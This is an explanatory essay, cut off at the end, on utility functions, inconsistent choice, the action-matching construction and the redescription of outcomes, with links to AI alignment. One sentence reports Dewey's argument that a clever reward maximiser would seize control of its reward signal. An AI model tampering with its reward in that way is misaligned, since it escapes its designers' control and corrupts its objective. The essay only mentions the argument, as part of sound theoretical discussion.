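# Can irrational agents be modelled with a utility function, and does the model help AI alignment?

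## Utility functions, preferences and irrational choice

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and AI researchers use them both to design machines and to describe the people those machines are supposed to help. The underlying theory assumes consistent choices, but people are often inconsistent. They may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, drop plans they made a month ago, or answer a question differently when it is rephrased. Does it then make sense to say that a person has a utility function, and if so, would it help a machine built to serve that person?

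In AI research, the alignment question can be posed as an assistance game, a mathematical model in which one person and one machine share a utility function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out the model's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Inconsistent behaviour causes trouble for the third principle, because the machine needs some account of what the contradictions mean.

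### Preferences, outcomes and numbers

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person or a program. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the standard textbook definition, in which every agent implements a function from the sequence of things it has perceived to its actions. A policy is a rule of this kind that covers every situation the agent could face. It specifies what the agent does in each situation, but not what the agent wants.

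A preference is a comparison between options. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it finds A strictly better (A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not), and A ~ B means that it finds them equally good. Many economists hold the "revealed preference" view, on which to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The two views differ when someone has to pick between options she cannot compare. Her pick settles her preference on the first view, but may not on the second.

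Outcomes are the things a utility function assigns numbers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She can end up dry and unburdened (utility 10), dry but carrying an umbrella (5), or wet (0), and the chance of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because she is certain to end up dry but carrying it. Leaving it has a lower expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

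If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking is not enough to identify the best choice, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too. It is far from obvious what in a person's preferences could determine those sizes.

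### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), using preferences over lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in a set. The notation pA + (1 − p)B means the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The prizes can themselves be lotteries, and the theory treats such a nested lottery as equivalent to the simple one with the same final probabilities. The theory assumes an agent that has preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, and whose preferences meet four conditions.

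- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: a middling option always has a matching gamble between a better and a worse one. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing into two lotteries leaves their order alone. For any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

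Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes for which L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a positive, so it differs from u only in its scale and zero point, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius.

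A holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities can be assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok must have the same utility as the lottery. With Amsterdam set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, that utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If we had instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4, and every new number would be four times the old one plus one.

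She can now use the numbers to compare offers she has never seen. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth 0.375 on the first scale and 2.5 on the other. A 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth 0.4 and 2.6, so she should take the second offer whichever scale she uses.

In the proof, we first rank the outcomes and give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The in-between outcome's utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how good the lottery is. Any lottery is therefore as good as a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble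 is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger one.

The theorem doesn't put different people's utilities on a common scale, which matters to anyone who hopes to serve several people at once. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

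Each condition has its critics. Completeness requires people to be able to rank any two outcomes, but a sensible person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that completeness was a realistic idealisation. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for $10. Many people deny this, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

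Independence is the condition with the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is cut to nothing in both options, many people switch to the risky one. But the two options always pay the same on those tickets, so under independence the cut should make no difference. In utilities, the first choice requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Many people see nothing wrong with this pattern. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found preferences of this kind in 17 of 29 subjects in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Descriptive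 Decision Theory* (2017) lists their result among several early confirmations.

The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything. The traveller may choose by gut feeling, but if her preferences meet the four conditions, she chooses *as if* she were comparing expected utilities. Some theorists also hold that people fit this description because they really do have desires of those strengths. That is a further claim, and several philosophers have resisted it. One objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that anyone we can represent as maximising expected utility we can also represent as failing to maximise it, if we give her odd enough degrees of belief, so we need a reason to prefer the first representation. The Encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the derived function may have little to do with what the agent actually desires, but suggest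 that her desires are still the best explanation of why the function fits. That seems reasonable for an agent who meets the conditions, but we do not yet have a function for an agent who violates them.

### Three inconsistent choosers

An agent is irrational, in the sense used here, if its choices are inconsistent with one another, which can happen in quite different ways. Foolish goals do not make an agent irrational, since someone who cares only about collecting string can meet all four conditions.

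If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no utility function over A, B and C fits its choices, because the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. Such an agent may also pay for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. In 1969 Tversky reported real people doing something like this. He used five gambles, with chances of winning that rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents. A significant number of his subjects preferred each gamble to the next but preferred the last to the first. Tversky's explanation was that neighbouring chances look alike, so people choose by the prize, but the difference in chances between the first and last gambles is too big to miss. Other researchers have replicated the result, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia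 of Philosophy, they still disagree about how much evidence there is for circular preferences in general. Circular preferences are best treated as the clearest case of inconsistency, though perhaps not the most common.

A second person changes her preference between two payments as they get closer. On 1 June, she would rather have $110 on 2 July than $100 on 1 July, but when 1 July arrives she takes the $100. She would behave this way if she valued each sum by dividing it by 1 + 0.2t, where t is the number of days until she gets it. On 1 June, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3. On 1 July, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about 92. Her preferences are orderly on each date, so a utility function fits each set, but the two functions rank the same two payments in opposite orders.

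The third case is a patient who accepts an operation when the surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, but refuses when the surgeon says that 10 per cent die. The odds are the same both times. A utility function that assigns one number to having the operation and another to going without it can't fit both choices, because the operation's number would have to be higher for the patient to accept and lower for the patient to refuse.

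People can also appear irrational when, arguably, they are not. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who must choose between two options she cannot compare. She may in effect toss a coin, and so choose differently the next time she meets the same pair. A machine that assumes her preferences are complete would classify the reversal as a mistake. This situation is common in AI development, where companies train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, usually without letting the judge say that the answers are incomparable. Some of the apparent error in such data may come from requiring judges to choose.

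*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests several families of language models on the same four conditions and finds that models which reason at length before answering meet them more often than models which answer straight away. It concludes that models without such reasoning often fail even these basic requirements, and then estimates utilities only for a model that reasons.

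### Three jobs for a model

Whether a utility function can model any of these agents depends on what the model is for. The term "utility function" covers at least three uses, and people often switch between them when arguing about irrational agents.

The least demanding task for a model is to reproduce the choices an agent has already made. A list of those choices can do this perfectly. For any behaviour, some utility function can too, provided the modeller is free to decide what counts as an outcome.

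Predicting what the agent will do in situations nobody has yet observed is harder, but the formula for the woman with the $100 can do it. If the formula is right, she will take $1,000 today over $1,100 tomorrow, but she will wait a day to turn $100 into $130. Even if she does, she may not be dividing tomorrow's amount by 1.2 in her head, because a model can predict choices well and still be wrong about how the agent makes them.

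In an assistance game, the utility function must also represent what the agent wants. Suppose a machine looks after this woman's money and could lock it away until 2 July. She may want the $110 but give in to temptation on the day, in which case the machine should lock the money away. Or she may want what she takes on the day, and simply have been bad, a month earlier, at imagining how she would feel, in which case the machine should leave the money available. The formula predicts the same choices in both cases. Mindermann and Armstrong argue more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that observing an agent's policy cannot determine its reward function (a utility function given step by step, as the agent acts) when nobody knows how rational the agent is.

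Utility functions also serve as a standard for how an agent ought to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the claim that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising a utility function from the claim that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility. People who switch options in Allais's problem are evidence against the first claim. They are evidence against the second only if switching is not a mistake, and we cannot tell that from their choices alone.

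## The proof that any behaviour maximises some utility function

The proof that any behaviour, however inconsistent, maximises some utility function takes only a few lines. Daniel Dewey (2011) gave it in a draft of *Learning what to value*, while comparing designs for very intelligent machines. One design is a reward maximiser, which tries to collect as much as it can of an external reward signal. Dewey argued that a clever enough reward maximiser would predictably misbehave by seizing control of the signal. Another design, the "O-maximiser", uses its own utility function to score whole histories of actions and observations. O-maximisers have no typical behaviour, because every agent can be written as an O-maximiser.

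### Dewey's construction

In Dewey's set-up, at each step k an agent performs an action, y_k, and then receives an observation, x_k, from its surroundings. The expression yx_{<k} stands for all the actions and observations before step k. The agent acts by a rule A, so that y_k = A(yx_{<k}). The rule can be as foolish as we like, provided it gives exactly one action for every possible past.

Now define a utility function U over histories:

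- U = 1 if, at every step n of the history, the action y_n is the one that A gives for the past up to that point.
- U = 0 if the history contains any other action.

This is the action-matching utility function. Suppose a machine maximises the expected value of this function, with any beliefs about what it will observe. If it follows A, every history that could result scores 1, so its expected utility is 1. No plan can do better, because U is never above 1. If it departs from A in a situation it has a 20 per cent chance of reaching, every history that passes through that situation scores 0, and its expected utility is at most 0.8. The best plan is therefore to do what A does in every situation that has any chance of arising, so the machine behaves exactly like the original agent.

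The machine's beliefs make no difference to this argument. A different chance of rain could have changed the walker's choice about the umbrella. A machine with the action-matching function still maximises expected utility, but it does the same thing whatever probability it assigns to rain, because following A scores 1 in both rain and sun.

A utility function over histories can now fit the patient whose answer depends on how the surgeon describes the odds. It assigns 1 to the two histories in which the patient accepts when the surgeon mentions survival or refuses when the surgeon mentions deaths, and 0 to the other two. This works because the outcome now includes the surgeon's wording.

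### Shah's version and the twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a version of the proof that scores the agent at each step. If h is the history of the world so far and a is an action, U(h, a) is 1 when the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy has a lower total score.

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which we can picture as a set of motors wired to a number generator. Grace (2021) describes it as a creature twitching on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. The robot maximises this function, but *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, points out that it does not maximise the probability of its twitching. A robot that did would protect its power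 supply, and a clever one might collect spare parts. Shah's robot would simply break down one day and lie still, and the function would still return 1.

The construction applies even to objects without minds, such as rocks. According to the same reply, every object in the universe maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others it might have had. Shah wanted to show that a system can fit the description of an expected utility maximiser without pursuing goals, and therefore that the description alone cannot establish that advanced AI is dangerous.

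The step-by-step version can fail when an agent can end its own run. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step, and to sit still from then on if it somehow stays on. Switching off scores 1 and ends the run. If the run could last ten steps, a machine that maximises its total score would stay on instead, because it would lose the first point but score 9 by sitting still for the remaining steps. Giving no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because staying on then scores 0. Dewey's all-or-nothing function already has this feature, and both versions work unchanged if runs never end.

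### The agent with circular choices

The hardest of the earlier cases is the agent that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The construction assigns a number to each pair of a menu and a choice from that menu, rather than to each of the three items. There are three menus with two choices each, so the function has six entries.

| Menu | What the agent takes | What the agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
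| A or B | A: utility 1 | B: utility 0 |
| B or C | B: utility 1 | C: utility 0 |
| C or A | C: utility 1 | A: utility 0 |

The agent takes the entry with the higher number on every menu, so the function fits. If the three menus are equally likely, the agent's expected utility is 1. An orderly agent that ranked A above B and B above C would choose differently only on the third menu. That choice is a mistake by the standard of this table, so the orderly agent's expected utility would be only 2/3.

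The circle no longer causes a contradiction, because taking A when the alternative is B is now a different outcome from taking A when the alternative is C. The first has a utility of 1 and the second has a utility of 0. The six utilities are compared only in three separate pairs, so they don't form a circle.

Suppose the agent also pays a penny for each swap, and goes from A to C to B and back to A. It ends up with what it started with, minus three pennies. The action-matching function gives 1 to this history and 0 to the one in which the agent keeps A and its money, so whatever error led to the swaps is now part of the agent's utility function.

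### What the proof needs

The function must be allowed to depend on the agent's situation and actions, because one that depends only on which item the agent ends up holding cannot fit circular choices. Ordinary preferences can depend on the situation too. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want a jam one next, and a fixed number for each kind of sandwich can't express that. The proof goes much further, because it lets any detail of the past change the value of an action by any amount.

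The proof also needs the agent's complete policy, not just a record of its past choices. If we have watched the circular chooser with only the first two menus, we can fill in four of the six entries in the table. The last two could go either way. One way gives the agent circular preferences and the other gives it a consistent ranking, and both fit everything we have seen. We are always in this position with people, since nobody has seen what a person would do in every situation.

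The function exists for any agent with a definite rule. Defenders of the construction usually say that it covers every *computable* agent, meaning one whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Computability matters if we want to build a machine that calculates the function's values and acts on them.

An agent that chooses at random has no rule of the required kind. Suppose it takes A with probability q and B otherwise, in exactly the same situation each time. Its expected utility is q·u(A) + (1 − q)·u(B), which is highest at q = 1 if u(A) is even slightly larger than u(B), and at q = 0 if u(B) is larger. An agent that tosses a coin can therefore maximise expected utility only if the two utilities are equal, in which case every value of q is equally good. The same utility function then fits an agent that takes A nine times in ten and one that takes it one time in ten, so it can't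 be used to distinguish them.

There are two ways round this. If we can see the coin, we can count how it lands as part of the situation, and give a utility of 1 to "heads, takes A" and "tails, takes B". This works for a computer program whose random numbers come from a known starting number. Or we can treat tossing the coin as a third action, with a higher utility than taking A or taking B without a toss. That explains why the agent tosses the coin, but not which item it gets. If the twitching robot's number generator is truly random and we can't observe its output in advance, we can give 1 to the robot's actual movements only after it has made them.

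The action-matching function takes only the values 0 and 1, but that doesn't seem to disqualify it as a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because outcomes can have just two utilities while lotteries over them have expected utilities anywhere from 0 to 1. A better objection is that von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from preferences over lotteries, and we have no such preferences for the circular chooser. We could change the 1s in its table to 5, 80 and 3, leave the 0s alone, and the choices would still fit, so the sizes of the gaps don't measure how much the agent cares.

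### The "Texas Sharpshooter" dispute

Tyler (2011) recommended Dewey's draft that April in a Usenet thread also titled *Learning What to Value*. The same year, users of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, argued about the proof while discussing *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a post by multifoliaterose on whether to fund long-shot projects with enormous possible benefits. Several people in the discussion talked about "their utility function", and one commenter lost patience with them. The commenter wrote that they should stop using the model because people are inconsistent and confused about their own values, and everyone on the site knows the model is wrong.

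Another commenter answered that humans do have utility functions, quoting Dewey's proof. The commenter said that any computable agent has one, and saw this generality as an attraction of the theory. A third replied that the proof merely assigns 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to whatever it doesn't do, and called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a man who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the bullet holes and shows off his aim. The third commenter objected that people can calculate such a function only in hindsight, so the agent doesn't use it to choose and an observer can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

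The defender said that this missed the point of the proof, which is that we can build a utility-maximising model that does the same things as the agent in the same environment. The critic agreed that we can build something, but asked what it would contain. The model has to run a copy of the agent to find out which action has utility 1. It then labels that action "utility 1" and performs it. The critic thought that the label had no effect on what the model did. The defender replied that the label was essential because, without it, the model wouldn't be a utility maximiser and the proof would fail.

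The defender was right that the function exists and that maximising it reproduces the behaviour, and nothing the critic said counts against the proof. The charge of hindsight is slightly too strong, because if we know the agent's rule, we can work out the utilities before the agent acts. But then the prediction comes from the rule, which we had before we wrote down any utilities. If we don't know the rule, as with a person, the critic is right that we have to wait for the choice before we can assign the utilities. Dewey had introduced the construction with the word "trivially", and one participant noticed that what looked like a later version of the paper left it out.

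A more moderate commenter accepted economists' use of utility functions to model large numbers of people, since such models are simple and fairly accurate. The commenter objected when people think they can see such a function in an individual, often themselves. A machine does contain one if its designers wrote it into the program, but for a human, Dewey's proof guarantees only that an outsider with complete knowledge of the person's behaviour could write one down.

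### Very complex functions and simpler ones

Elsewhere in the same discussion, the commenter jsteinhardt accepted the proof but suspected that the functions it produces might be extremely complicated, and perhaps impossible to compute. The defender replied that the whole universe, including people, may well be computable. This doesn't address the worry about complexity, because a function that reproduces everything a person does may have to include a preference for sneezing at a particular second.

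Another reply was that many utility functions will fit what a person has done, but the complicated ones aren't a problem if we give more weight to the simple ones. This idea came from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning in which each extra bit, or yes-or-no answer, in a hypothesis's description halves its initial plausibility.

To estimate how much this could help, take an agent that chooses between twenty items, two at a time. There are 190 possible pairs, so a table like the one above has 380 entries, and it takes 190 bits to specify which item the agent picks from each pair. If the agent ranks the items and always picks the higher one, the ranking is enough to describe its choices. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, so specifying one takes roughly 61 bits. When both descriptions fit, the prior odds favour the ranking by about 2^129 to 1. If the agent follows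 its ranking except on one pair, specifying the exception takes only about 8 more bits, so the description is still far shorter than the table. If the agent's choices follow no pattern, no description is much shorter than the table.

So no one has to use the action-matching function just because it exists. People mostly act for purposes that others can understand, which suggests that shorter functions will usually explain much of their behaviour, even if they need some exceptions. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't settle whether those exceptions are mistakes or things the person wants.

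### Which job the construction does

The construction reproduces the behaviour of every agent with a definite policy. This refutes the claim that no utility function could fit an irrational person. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the modeller has to specify all of the agent's behaviour to construct the function.

Such a utility function fails first at prediction. If we offer the circular chooser a new item, D, against A, the table has no entry for the pair, and the other six entries don't help fill it in. A traveller's utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam did help predict new choices, because they applied to lotteries that nobody had yet offered her. Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that a utility function is meant to explain and predict choices, so defining it by those choices makes the explanation circular. The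 function becomes useful only if what we learn in one context lets us predict what the agent will do in another.

Edmonds's example is a chess player early in a game. The player can't work out which moves will win, so they rely on rough signs such as the number of pieces left, control of the central squares and the time on the clock. After each move, we could say how much weight the player must have given to each sign. But the weights may change with the position and the opponent, and may even differ when the same two people reach the same position again. Edmonds concludes that the weights are a result of the player's decision and do not explain it. This is even more obviously true of the 1s in an action-matching function.

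The construction also fails to show what an agent wants. Suppose the woman who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100 has her money looked after by a machine that tries to maximise her action-matching function. If the machine locks the money away until 2 July, she will respond as her policy dictates, and the history scores 1. If it leaves the money within her reach, she will take the $100, and the history also scores 1. If it gives the money to a stranger, she will again respond as her policy dictates, and the score will still be 1. As long as she acts by her own policy, everything the machine could do has the same value, so the function gives it no reason to choose one action over another.

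## How the description of outcomes decides whether choices can be inconsistent

The action-matching function can fit circular choices because it treats "B when A was on offer" and "B when C was on offer" as different outcomes. Philosophers were arguing about this way of describing outcomes twenty years before Dewey's proof. They started with people whose choices look inconsistent but sensible. Describing the outcomes in more detail seemed a natural way to defend these people, but the same method can make anyone's choices count as consistent.

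### Maurice, the polite guest and Allais

In 1991 the philosopher John Broome described a traveller called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it's cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because Rome is cultured.

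Maurice's choices are circular if the outcomes are home, Rome and mountaineering. All three choices become consistent if we split home into two outcomes and assign a utility of 3 to staying home without being a coward, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to staying home as a coward. Because the description now includes his reason, we can also predict a new choice. If a storm warning made it sensible to avoid the mountains, staying home would no longer be cowardly, and we would expect him to stay.

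Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest choosing a slice of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. Offered only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one. Her choices break a condition even more basic than transitivity, which is that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. No fixed preference among the slices can produce her choices, but she is only being polite by never taking the largest slice offered.

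We could describe each outcome by what the guest takes and what she leaves for others. Baccelli and Mongin object that the two menus then have no outcomes in common, so the condition holds only because it never applies. They make the same objection to describing the slices by rank, but it seems mistaken there, because "largest" and "second largest" appear on both menus. The guest takes the second largest from both, so the condition applies and she meets it. Describing slices by rank also lets us predict that she will take the second largest of five.

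In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Here she learns something about her host from the longer menu, so "tea" no longer means the same visit.

To count the Allais choices as consistent, we have to describe the outcome of winning nothing in more detail. The prizes in Allais's original version are in millions of francs, and we can picture each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered balls.

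| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0, with disappointment | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0, without disappointment | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to play safe in the first choice and take the risk in the second. His defenders can say that winning nothing hurts more when you have given up a certain fortune.

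Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning 100 million a utility of 10, and winning 500 million a utility of 12. In the second choice, the risky option has an expected utility of 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 and the safe one 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, so she takes the risk. In the first choice, the safe option has an expected utility of 10 and the risky one 1.2 + 0.89 × 10 = 10.1, so she should take the risk again. But if disappointment lowers the utility of the outcome on ball 11 by 20 in the first choice, the risky option's expected utility falls to 9.9, so she maximises expected utility by choosing the safe option there and the risky one in the second choice.

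Baccelli and Mongin object that this description is incomplete. Someone who plays safe and draws ball 5 has missed out on 500 million, which may hurt too. If this regret lowers her utility by more than 1 unit, the expected utility of the safe option in the first choice falls below 9.9, and she should take the risk. Baccelli and Mongin also tried the existing mathematical theories of regret and disappointment, but with these they could either preserve the threatened condition or reproduce Allais's choices, not both.

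### Dreier's argument

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the thought of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. His choices seem foolish, but we can defend him exactly as we defended Maurice. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", we can rank the first above Renault and the second below Volkswagen, and his preferences no longer form a circle.

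The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, under such descriptions, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that the theory is empty, both as a description of choice and as a standard for it, unless we limit how outcomes can be interpreted.

Redescribing outcomes most threatens the moderate version of a view named after David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including circular ones, while extreme Humeans don't. If we can remove every circular preference by redescribing the outcomes, the moderate view permits as much as the extreme one.

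The philosopher James Dreier set out the problem in 1996. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can care about anything, including what else was on offer.
2. We must therefore describe outcomes finely enough to include anything the agent might care about. Otherwise we would accuse Maurice and the polite guest of mistakes they haven't made.
3. Any two actual choices differ in some way. Even if the menus look the same, the choices happen at different times.
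4. So the option someone rejects on one occasion is never exactly the option they take on another, and no series of actual choices forms a circle.

The conditions of rationality therefore still apply, but no behaviour could violate them. The second premise is the weakest, because it requires our description to distinguish everything an agent might care about. Dreier and Broome both offer ways to be more selective about which differences to include.

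### Asking the agent, or requiring indifference

Dreier's remedy is to ask what distinction the agent was making between outcomes. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because if mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering. But he can imagine staying at home without being a coward, and tell us whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. His preferences are consistent if he would, and inconsistent if he wouldn't or if cowardice never crossed his mind.

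Herb can pass this test too, because he can sincerely say that he prefers Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat beside Volkswagen. Filipović objects that these answers don't make his choices more sensible, and that anyone with circular choices could give similar answers. Baccelli and Mongin add that asking may work for the polite guest, but someone facing the Allais choices may not recognise, or even understand, the theorist's description of her outcomes. An observer who sees only her choices can't ask her.

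Broome limits which preferences a rational agent can have. He thinks we should treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, a rational agent must be indifferent between them. Maurice may treat staying home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from staying home otherwise, if turning them down really is cowardly. Herb wants only a high return, and a Fiat share pays the same whatever else was on the list, so for him Fiat is a single outcome and his preferences are circular again.

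This rule needs a way to decide which preferences are rational, and consistency alone can't provide one. Filipović considers a version of Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice, but expects to watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home. He would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we need to know whether it makes the evening worse in a way he may rationally care about, but the rule was supposed to settle that.

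Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, raises a different objection to Broome's rule. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's rule, x and y must have the same utility for her, so by paying she fails to maximise her expected utility. Yet she is acting in line with her desires. Schwarz thinks we should give x the higher utility and say that her desire is irrational. This seems right for anyone who wants to model irrational agents, because Broome's rule would leave out the preferences that make them irrational.

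Schwarz would put no limits on how outcomes can be redescribed, and thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they apply utility to material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how goals, beliefs and actions fit together, so their utility function covers everything the agent ultimately cares about. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits the philosophers' model, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. The model therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies what the agent cares about.

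### Can a money pump settle the description?

An agent can lose money by trading in a circle even when his finely described preferences contain no circle, so such losses don't settle whether his choices are inconsistent. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a small fee to swap it for Rome, and another to swap Rome for staying at home. A trader then offers him mountaineering again. Turning it down to stay at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third fee and is back where he started.

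Broome answers that the trader has cheated by turning a blameless evening at home into a cowardly one. He compares the trader to a thief who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knew nothing Maurice didn't know, so consistent preferences over finely described outcomes don't protect him from this kind of loss. The argument from exploitation works only if outcomes are things people can exchange, such as trips and shares. We can't use it to determine which finer description is correct.

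Filipović would describe outcomes coarsely and accept that circular preferences are sometimes rational. Someone with such preferences who takes the first acceptable offer and then stops never completes a circle of trades. The practical danger may be small in any case. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies of people who break the conditions for consistent choice, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them through such trades.

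### Preferences among hypothetical lotteries

Defenders of utility theory can also reply that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to preferences over every lottery on a set of outcomes, including many that nobody will ever face. A complete set of these preferences can violate the conditions even if we describe the outcomes very finely.

Maurice might prefer Rome to mountaineering, but prefer a coin toss between mountaineering and a blameless evening at home to a coin toss between Rome and the same evening at home. These preferences violate independence, so no assignment of utilities to his four outcomes gives expected utilities that match them.

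The reply is correct, but it depends on a fixed list of outcomes. If "Rome after a coin toss" can count as a different outcome from "Rome for certain", the violation disappears again. The reply also requires evidence that choices can't provide. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and an evening at home on which he never turned mountaineering down, because choosing the evening at home would mean turning it down. We have to take his word for which he would prefer.

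We can reset a computer program and see what it does in thousands of situations, but however many we try, we learn only its policy, and an action-matching function fits every complete policy. To find a violation, we would need the program's preferences between histories that it never gets to choose between, and it may not have any such preferences.

So calling preferences coherent makes sense only relative to a stated set of outcomes. Once the set is fixed, the requirement is strict. An agent that chose between each pair of ten items by tossing a coin would have only about a one in ten million chance of looking consistent. Economists rely on this when they test purchase data for consistency, treating quantities of goods as the outcomes. But a fixed description can be too coarse, and then someone like Maurice fails the test even though he has a good reason for his choices.

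### Behaviour that no step-by-step reward can express

AI researchers also have to choose how to describe outcomes when they write a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state of the program's surroundings and the action it takes there. Earlier events don't affect the reward unless the state records them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

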